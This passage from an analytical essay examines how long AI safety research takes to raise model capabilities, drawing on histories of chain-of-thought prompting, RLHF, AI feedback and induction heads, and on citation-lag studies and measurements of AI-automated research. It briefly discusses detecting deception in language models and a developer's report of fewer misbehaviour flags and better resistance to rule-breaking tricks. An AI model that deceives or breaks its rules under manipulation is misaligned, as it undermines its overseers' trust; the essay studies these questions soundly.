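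A sceptic can still argue that interpretability contributed little to that success. NVIDIA's hybrids kept attention for the task that state space models performed poorly on, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a hybrid can do well even if its other layers fail the induction test. The lasting result is clearly a more efficient way to process long texts. It is partly linked to the study of induction heads, but nobody has measured how much worse today's hybrids would be without that research.

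Hobbhahn and Chan agree that most past progress in AI came from broad ideas and trial and error rather than a detailed understanding of networks. But they warn against treating this record as proof that interpretability is harmless. They expect tools that are more useful for safety to be more useful for capabilities too, so the small effect so far may only mean the tools were weak. In 2025, Potts was optimistic about the field but couldn't point to a case where interpretability had clearly made AI safer, which fits this explanation.

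Another researcher quoted in the post thinks that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. The researcher sees a high risk that this understanding would lead to massive capability gains, because people found today's designs mostly by guesswork and much better ones probably exist.

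## Why do capability effects arrive late?

A finding can take years to make AI systems more capable for several unrelated reasons. The method may work only on larger models than anyone has trained, or it may need another ingredient that doesn't exist yet. It may already work, but for a use that nobody has tried. Developers may know that it works but have no reason to use it, or may use it without telling anyone. Most of the delays in the four histories had more than one of these causes. A good test at publication can detect some of these causes but not others, which matters to anyone who scores research early.

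### Methods that need scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which methods were responsible for this reduction.

Researchers trained small Transformers and removed one refinement at a time, such as a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's connections) or a newer way of marking word order. Most refinements had a compute-equivalent gain below 2, so a model lacking one of them would have needed less than twice the training computation to perform as well. All the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of language model, gave a gain of only 7.9. Adding estimates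 for untested methods brought the total to about 76.

The researchers then trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable, because text is not fully predictable. The rest fell with training computation C roughly as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. The ratio of these exponents is about 1.39, so an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^1.39 to match a Transformer trained with C. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in computation. In the experiments it grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Four refinements added to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, so they probably help about as much at any size.

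Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the training computation of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Better division of computation between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | No, or hardly |
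| Total | about 3,360 | |

These factors multiply, so the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

The total is unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain either way.

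The study also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI considers a large part of the explanation. Patel and Han tested this in September 2026, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They paired model designs and public text collections from different years and trained each pairing with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model design a gain of 3.7. But they warn that many design improvements may help only in larger models, and that careful data selection may matter less there. Their ranking may therefore not hold for the larger models that developers sell.

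Scale delays capability effects because a method that looks modest in a small experiment may be worth hundreds of times more computation a few years later. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Small experiments can also overstate a method's value. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when little computation was used, but not filtering at all was best with enough computation.

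Small experiments can often show that a method works, but less often how much it will help at larger scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated the computation used in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more computation than training GPT-2. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train GPT-3.

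Larger experiments shorten this kind of delay. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a terrible version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, and the gain would still be obvious. Researchers without a large budget can still train models at several sizes and check whether the gain grows with size.

### Are sudden gains real?

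Gains that increase with model size are easier to predict if they increase smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where the increase apparently wasn't smooth. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. They also used the term for techniques that have no effect, or do harm, until the model is large enough.

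The model size at which a technique starts to help varies enormously. Training a model to use a scratchpad for eight-digit addition helped from about 40 million parameters, while step-by-step prompting on mathematical word problems needed 68 billion in the same family of models. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design, so this threshold depended partly on how the models were built.

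People can also mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in the method. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the test of word meanings, when given one example. OpenAI suspected the model's basic design and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design and about three times as many parameters. Brockman's 2020 report of 69% on the development questions, if it holds up, suggests that a better prompt might have achieved some of the same improvement.

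Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. Suppose a model of size s has an underlying skill z = a log s + b, and the model passes a test only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The test result then jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, even though the skill rises smoothly.

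A test that demands an exact answer has a similar effect. If the answer is ten digits long and errors are independent, three models that get each digit right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.6%, 11% and 60% of the time. A tester who saw only the 0.6% score would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, and it rose with model size even while test scores were still near chance. But many of the jumps they found were on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to get a long answer exactly right. They also couldn't tell from the smoother measure at what model size the ordinary score would start to rise sharply.

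Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that continuous measures can mislead too. One of Schaeffer and colleagues' measures was the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has 0.75. The second model scores better, but neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that abilities appear once a model's pretraining error falls below a certain level, and that this turning point remains under continuous measures.

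Few researchers now argue that sudden jumps in capability are all genuine or all produced by the choice of metric. Even Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps might be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training.

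The scoring explanation seems weaker for techniques than for abilities. A strict test can hide a small benefit, but it shouldn't usually make a benefit look like a loss, and small models scored worse with step-by-step prompts than without them. Some of this could be noise, because the scores were so low. With a finer measure, people in 2020 would have had more warning that arithmetic was improving, but a researcher with only small models probably still couldn't have predicted that writing out the steps was about to become useful.

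### Missing ingredients

Some methods depend on a model's existing ability rather than its size, though larger models are often more capable. Reinforcement learning, the clearest example, strengthens whatever earned a reward, so it can't teach a model that never succeeds. Suppose a developer lets a model try each problem 64 times. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the model solves only 0.6% of problems at least once. At a 1% chance, it solves 47%, and at 5%, 96%. A training procedure that would waste money on a weak starting model could therefore be highly productive with a stronger one.

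Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning finally began to work for language models partly because the starting models had become good enough to earn some reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero fits this explanation, since it could already solve 15.6% of its examination problems before reinforcement learning began. Forethought also thinks the method probably works badly below a certain scale, but says nobody has measured this cleanly. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, any of which could explain a difference between two models.

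Other methods lack a reliable way to check answers. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on solutions to programming puzzles that a larger model had written. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5%. When the researchers first used a Python interpreter to remove the solutions that didn't work, the score rose to 38.2%, more than doubling the gain. This helps explain why training on written reasoning advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers with very little computation.

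Capabilities can arrive late because existing data isn't in a usable form. Standard cleaning software used to strip symbols and formatting from scientific papers, which ruined the mathematics. Google researchers kept the symbols and formatting for Minerva, a 2022 model. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two of the hardest problem sets.

Similarly, RLHF for language needed better language models before it could affect capabilities, and the idea behind Mamba needed a faster way to run its calculation on graphics chips.

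Researchers can sometimes test a method before everything it needs is available by using a substitute. People can check answers by hand before any software can, and easier problems can make up for the lack of a better starting model. If the method works with the substitute, the timing of its effect probably depends on when what it was missing becomes available, a narrower question that people can track from year to year.

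### Uses that nobody has tried

In July 2020, GPT-3 could already do step-by-step arithmetic if given the right prompt, but it took time for someone to try that prompt and measure the result. Davidson and colleagues' review of techniques added to models after training gives an idea of how much ability can go unused in this way.

The estimates of compute-equivalent gain are often lower limits. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored higher on GSM8K when prompted to write out its steps than PaLM with 540 billion did without that prompt. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much computation, and the prompt's gain was at least about ninefold. The estimate for process supervision is rougher. Process supervision raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points in a setting where 200 times as much computation raised it by 20. If accuracy rises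 steadily with the logarithm of computation, the gain is 200^(8/20), or about eightfold.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | more than 9 on many tests | about 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on mathematics | about 200 times |
| Process supervision instead of checking only final answers | about 8 on mathematics | none |
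| InstructGPT's training | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many standard tests | none |

Gains measured in this unit can be misleading. The InstructGPT raters judged the same quality that the training had aimed at, which makes the method look better. A huge gain can also mean only that extra pretraining does little for the task. For Minerva with majority voting, one version of the calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues found implausible. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they used results from newer models.

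There are few more recent estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though reasoning models cost much more to run. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, November 2026) reported that some models keep improving when they get far more computation per task than they used in training. If so, a test with an ordinary amount of computation will miss part of what such a model can do, and anyone willing to pay for more can find it later.

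Wider access to a model than GPT-3's private beta allowed should shorten the search for such additions, since looking for them takes few resources. Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should leave a safety buffer by introducing precautions before a model's tested abilities reach the level they consider dangerous.

### From a result to a released model

A prompt can reach users on the day someone publishes it. A change to post-training can go into the next update of an existing model, but a new kind of layer usually has to wait until a developer pretrains another model from scratch. Because of this difference alone, NVIDIA would have adopted Mamba more slowly than OpenAI adopted preference training, even if both companies had been equally keen.

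Barnett's catalogue dates 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, which appeared in December 2024. DeepSeek had developed five of them itself, all less than a year earlier. The median age of the 12 from other organisations was about 39 months. Other developers had already used many of these 12, so their ages don't measure the delay before first adoption. DeepSeek probably also designed some of its own innovations with this model in mind. But the difference in age is large, and it makes sense that a company trusts and understands its own results sooner than other people's.

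Developers also have to spend money to confirm outside results. Barnett notes that showing a method works at scale may take much more computation than inventing it, and that only some of the original papers include such a demonstration. A quarter of the innovations he catalogued needed almost no computation to develop, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. A developer has to check that such a method is faster, but not whether it makes the model worse.

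The benefit may also be smaller than the paper reported. Multiplying the gains from Gundlach and colleagues' individual changes predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Improvements overlap, so a new one helps a developer with a well-tuned recipe less than it helps a researcher who started from a plain model.

How soon a result affects capabilities depends partly on whether companies have a motive to use it. According to Millidge, progress between 2022 and 2024 came largely from bigger models and more data, and large companies were more willing to try new designs and optimisers by 2025. Plausibly, few companies wanted to risk an expensive training run on an unfamiliar design while making models bigger still reliably improved them. Preference training, by contrast, was cheap and made a difference that customers noticed immediately.

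Publishing results at several model sizes would make it easier for a developer to say yes. A rival's success probably does more.

### Gains that outsiders can't see

Secrecy delays only when the public learns of a result. In *Will scaling work*, written before the first reasoning models came out, Patel describes asking researchers at large AI companies why they were so sure that self-play would work for language models. In self-play, a model improves by generating and judging its own attempts. The researchers seemed eager to explain, then remembered that they couldn't. If they had in mind something like the training behind o1, then insiders already expected the result during part of the 31 months between Wei and colleagues' paper on step-by-step prompting and o1's release. We can't tell from Patel's account whether they had this in mind, because none of them told him what they were working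 on.

The same problem affects attempts to measure overall progress. Barnett had to leave out the closed models of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about the computation they spend on post-training for anyone to work out a reliable trend, although much recent progress has come from post-training.

Even full disclosure wouldn't settle who deserves credit. The individual gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments multiply to more than the combined gain, so there is no single correct way to divide it. Whichever method a researcher adds last will tend to look less valuable. Credit also depends on the comparison. Consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs with the same training budget grows by about 63% a year,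 while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. Both descriptions are accurate, but a historian who picked the first could credit new ideas with gains that came from spending more on computation.

Developers could remove much of the uncertainty about dates by saying when they first used a method. DeepSeek's unusually open reports are the main reason this history includes anything definite about AI feedback in a rival's model.

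### The causes in each history

| History | Up to the first demonstration | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Search: GPT-3 could already do it, but few people had access and nobody ran a full comparison | Missing ingredients: starting models good enough for reinforcement learning, and a way to train them at scale. Secrecy hides when developers had these |
| Training on human preferences | Missing ingredients: capable pretrained language models and consistent labels | Adoption: OpenAI had to extend the method from summaries to customers' requests and build a product |
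| AI feedback | Search: nobody had compared AI and human labels on ordinary helpfulness | Adoption by rivals, with secrecy about any earlier use |
| Induction heads | Search: somebody had to turn the finding into a test for new designs | Missing ingredients, then scale and adoption: fast algorithms, larger models and new pretraining runs. Credit remains unclear |

A test at publication could most easily have revealed the effect of step-by-step prompting, if the tester had thought to include the working. Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels was also a fairly direct extension of what Anthropic had published. For induction heads, a tester would have had to invent a new kind of layer, which is itself research.

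Small experiments can partly detect whether a gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs, which was enough to distinguish a gain that grows with computation from one that stays constant. It wasn't enough to determine how large the gain would be at a leading developer's scale, and no set of small models can rule out an effect that appears only at a larger scale than those tested. When a result depends on a missing ingredient, a tester can identify the ingredient and perhaps try a substitute, but can't know when the ingredient itself will become available.

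Testing a method can't show whether a company will want to use it. At most, a tester can note what adoption would require, such as a new prompt or a new pretraining run. Testers also can't detect secret use, so a method that scores low at publication may already be in use at some developer.

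## How typical are these delays, and are they getting shorter?

Step-by-step prompting, RLHF, AI feedback and induction heads have well-documented histories because they led to something useful. People look for the first paper on a technique once it matters, but few do this for a safety result that nobody used. These cases therefore show that an effect can take years to appear, but we can't use them to estimate how often safety research affects capabilities or how long the effect takes on average.

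### Counting only the successes

Suppose safety researchers publish 200 results in one year, and 20 of them eventually make models more capable: eight after one year, six after three years and six after eight years. The true rate is 10%, and the average lag is 3.7 years.

A historian looking back after five years can see only 14 of the 20 effects, and their average lag is about 1.9 years. Suppose five of the 14 have become famous and the historian studies those.

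| Results the historian counts | Number | With an effect | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous successes | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Famous successes and ten well-known results with no effect | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| All results, after five years | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| All results, after eight years | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Adding some failures is the obvious correction, but here it still leaves the rate more than three times too high.

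The average lag could be biased in either direction. Tracking results for only five years cuts the average roughly in half. But historians may prefer cases with unusually long delays, because long delays make better stories.

Two safety ideas from 2018 may belong on the list of failures. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, which copies of an AI system answer. Developers then train a new system to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with that system. Safety researchers discussed both ideas at length, but neither is publicly known to have produced a large gain in a leading developer's released model.

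This evidence is weak, because two failures picked from memory are no more representative than four successes, and developers keep many of their methods secret. Both ideas also resemble methods that did work. For example, STaR trained a model on successful examples of its own written reasoning, which is a little like amplification without the person. If OpenAI revealed that o1 came partly from work on amplification, that idea would count as a success with a lag of about six years.

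To estimate the typical delay fairly, someone would need to follow up every paper on a list chosen without hindsight, such as all the safety papers at one conference in 2018. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Delayed recognition in other sciences

Researchers who study citations have much better data on a related delay. They call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Anthony van Raan, who introduced the term in 2004, measured how long a paper slept, how few citations it got in that time, and how many it got in the four years after it woke. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) restates his finding that the chance of waking fell steeply with time for papers that almost nobody cited, and less steeply for papers with a few more citations. If AI research is similar, a safety method that a few groups keep using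 is more likely to have a late effect than one that everybody has dropped.

Van Raan had to choose cut-offs for what counted as sleep. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this with a score they called the beauty coefficient. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the actual count fell below that line:

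B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from publication to the best year.

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, and ℓ_t is the line's height that year. If a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and peaks at 20 in year 10, the line rises by 2 a year and B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If its citations rise steadily by 2 a year to the same peak, B is 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated this score for about 22.4 million papers. The scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The 15 highest-scoring papers slept for between 46 and 101 years, with a median of 67. One of them, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis (a standard way of simplifying data), woke in 2002. Most papers reach their citation peak early, so these 15 are not typical.

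Late recognition often came from outside the original field. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. For example, a 1977 social science paper about a small social network began to attract many citations about 30 years later, when network scientists adopted it as a test case. Designers of state space models similarly borrowed induction heads from interpretability, but after a much shorter delay.

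Even this study left out many failures. Ke and colleagues analysed only papers with at least one citation, which excluded about 36% of the roughly 35.2 million papers in their database.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, asked how well a paper's early citations predict its later ones. In their model, the total number of citations after t years is

c(t) = m [e^(λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

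The constant m is 30. For each paper, λ describes how strongly other scientists respond to it, μ how soon its citations come, and σ how slowly they fade. Φ rises from 0 to 1 over time, so a paper's final citation total is m(e^λ − 1), which is about 52 when λ is 1 and about 192 when λ is 2.

The researchers fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, then used it to predict citations over the next 25 years. The actual total fell within the predicted range for 93.5% of the papers. But for the papers that eventually got the most citations, early and late citations were no longer linked. The model also can't predict a revival with an outside cause. For example, citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged.

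These studies make it plausible that most AI safety results have any effect they will have fairly early, while a few important ones have theirs surprisingly late. But the studies' numbers don't carry over to AI safety. Citations measure attention, and a company can use a method without citing it or telling anyone. The timescales also differ. Preference training took 39 months to show its effect on language models and AI feedback took nine months, so a forecast that needed five years of citations would have come too late for both.

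### Electric motors in factories

An invention can also work for decades before it makes much difference to the economy. David (1990) described the best-known example, electric power, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a paper on why computers had done so little for productivity. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics!" Electric light bulbs appeared in 1879, and the first central power stations opened in 1881. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

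Factory buildings were a large part of the reason. As the History News Network explains, a steam-powered factory ran its production line from one huge engine. Owners stacked the floors around that engine, and belts drove all the machines at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory to suit the work. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920.

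David (1989) warned that the analogy between electricity and computers has many limitations if taken literally, and it has even more when applied to AI research. Pretraining a new model is the nearest equivalent to rebuilding a factory, but developers do it far more often. David also measured when factories became more productive, which was long after motors could drive machines. Similarly, a model can pass a test long before any business profits from it. His case is therefore a good guide to how slowly AI might change the economy, but not to how soon a safety paper might improve a model.

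### Why recent delays look short

The four AI histories seem to show lags shrinking quickly.

| Starting point | Months to demonstration |
|---|---|
| Preference training, June 2017 | 39 |
| Step-by-step prompting, July 2020 | 18 |
| Induction heads, March 2022 | 10 |
| AI feedback, December 2022 | 9 |

However, the delays in a list like this would probably get shorter for more recent results even if nothing had changed, because the longest delays for those results can't be observed yet. If delays of one, two, three, four, five and six years were always equally common, a historian at the end of 2026 could see every effect of results published at the end of 2020, and their average delay would be 3.5 years. For results from the end of 2022, only delays of up to four years would be visible, and the average would be 2.5 years. For results from the end of 2024, it would be 1.5 years.

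The same problem can affect citation studies. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites earlier evidence from physics, chemistry and engineering that a delay linked to the use of sleeping beauties in patents was getting shorter. Such a trend is convincing only if the researchers gave older and newer papers equal time to be used in patents. For AI, a fair comparison would measure what share of all the safety results from each year had a capability effect within, say, 24 months.

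### Faster copying and automated research

There is still good reason to expect shorter lags, because laboratories can copy each other within months. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after o1. But competitors knew from o1 that large gains were available and roughly where to look for them, while a safety paper doesn't attract that kind of attention if its use for capabilities has gone unnoticed.

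AI systems also do a growing share of the research that turns ideas into better models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. AI led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

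Anthropic built this prototype from its own Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for these measurements, and that using AI to rate AI's work is also a risk. The index also measures who does the work, not how much sooner it gets done, so a team could hand a quarter of its tasks to Claude and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

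CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can rerun the code and data behind a published paper and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Automated replication should help developers check other people's methods, but someone still has to notice that a safety paper is worth checking for a capability effect.

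According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that the overall pace of progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Mowshowitz gives its central estimate as about twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and says that METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase. The argument that nobody had seen a doubling is now much weaker, though the bottom of the range is still well below 2.

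Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is still better evidence than staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to survey questions of this kind.

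### What a faster pace does to a delay

Doubling the speed of research doesn't halve every lag. Suppose a method takes 12 months of research, followed by a 12-month wait for a large enough training run. If AI doubles only the speed of the research, the lag falls from 24 months to 18.

The wait for larger training runs could matter a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with the formula

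C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. But if T later doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400, and better algorithms that seemed useless account for half of that. Automated researchers could therefore produce many improvements whose effects all wait for new chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have favoured methods for large models because computation kept growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that work sooner on small models.

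AI also speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in elicitation or making models run faster, and less with new model designs. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, they found inexpensive improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If this pattern holds, a prompt that enables a model to do arithmetic should be found much sooner than it was in 2020, while a design like Mamba may still take years to be used in a large model.

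Whether the speedup will feed on itself is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, must increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. In their model, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both roughly tripled each year;
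- the response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale;
- the response of research effort to better AI, which must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

They estimated the actual response from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the response has been growing, so an average over the whole period may understate its current value.

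Secrecy can lengthen these delays. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study partly because publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, withholding them makes rivals slower to use the same methods. It also lengthens the lag that outsiders measure, even when the company itself acts on an idea within weeks. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

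Companies have begun to release a little more data. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve showing how their models' pretraining error had fallen over time. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," wrote Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But such a curve combines the effects of every improvement, so it can't show when any one of them began to help. Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to measure how fast algorithms are improving, how research spending divides between people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Those figures would show a lot about the pace of research, but not how long developers take to start using an outside idea.

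Barnett's catalogue of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 comes closer, because it dates each one. Repeating this for each year's leading open models would take fairly little work and could show whether developers are adopting outside ideas sooner. Researchers would have to allow for the growing number of papers, which lowers the average age of ideas even if developers adopt them no faster.

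## Do the benefits of safety research arrive before or after its costs?

A developer can sell a capability gain, or show it on a benchmark, as soon as it has one. Many benefits of safety research come later, when AI systems are dangerous enough to need it. A safety result that also raises capability can therefore cause harm before its safety benefits arrive. But some results make today's products safer long before anyone uses those results to build stronger models.

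The order of benefits and costs matters to anyone who accepts the principle of differential technology development, which is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea. The principle is easy to apply to two separate technologies, but much harder with a single paper that reduces risk in one year and increases it in another.

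### Why safety benefits can be slow to appear

Safety methods often work by preventing accidents, and nobody can count the accidents they prevented. Suppose a method cuts the yearly chance of a serious AI accident from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without an accident is then about 95% with the method and 90% without it, so five years without an accident would be almost no evidence that the method worked. By contrast, a developer that has made its model better at programming can usually show the improvement with a few days of tests.

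Some safety benefits also arrive only with larger models. Christiano worked on RLHF partly to prepare for more ambitious methods that use the same machinery, such as debate. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he conceded that most of this follow-up work didn't work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. He found this the most convincing argument that the early work had achieved little, since researchers could have waited and spent the time on methods suited to small models.

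RLHF was commercially useful in smaller models than the safety methods it was meant to prepare for. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when the InstructGPT model was so small that those methods hardly worked at its size.

### When the safety benefit comes first

Safety benefits are much easier to see when the failures are common. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that new training techniques made the model much harder to trick into breaking its rules than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI took these measurements itself, but users get any such improvement on the day of release.

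A safety method's effect on capabilities can take much longer to appear than its safety benefit. Constitutional AI reduced harmful answers from the start, but DeepSeek did not report using it for V3 until 24 months after the method was published. A reviewer assessing it six months after publication would have seen a measured safety gain and little sign of this wider use.

Nobody seems to have counted whether the benefits of safety research more often arrive before or after its costs. A reasonable guess is that work on frequent failures in existing products brings benefits early, while work on rare failures, or on systems that don't exist yet, brings them late.

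### A method that needs 36 months

An invented example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a safety method needs 36 months of work before developers can rely on it, and the first dangerous AI systems are due in 48 months. Developers then have 12 months to build the method into their models, find out where it fails and fix it. For simplicity, the example treats each of these months as equally valuable and ignores any benefit after the dangerous systems arrive.

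Now suppose the research also speeds up AI, and brings the dangerous systems forward by s months. If they would otherwise have arrived in T months, then

share of benefit lost = s / (T − 36),

as long as s is no greater than T − 36. The table shows what happens when s is one month.

| Dangerous systems originally due in | Months of use without the speed-up | Months of use with it | Share of benefit lost |
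|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 12 | 11 | 8% |
| 42 months | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| 37 months | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A month is a lot for one research result, given that Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the entire ChatGPT release. If a more ordinary paper brings the date forward by a day, the loss is about 0.3% in the first row and 3% in the last.

A score taken at month 6 would be the same in every row. The method is still a prototype then, with 30 months of work left. If a developer has already used it to raise a benchmark score by two points, a reviewer who counts only what has happened so far would record a small capability gain and no safety benefit, and would probably rate the research as harmful. That rating is much too harsh for the first row, where developers will still get 11 months of use from the method, and is correct for the last row only by luck. A reviewer who credits the method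 with its promised benefit would be roughly right about the first row and badly wrong about the last. Further tests of the method wouldn't help either reviewer, because the rows differ only in when dangerous systems will arrive. If the capability gain didn't appear until month 18, the promised benefit would be the only thing either reviewer could record at month 6.

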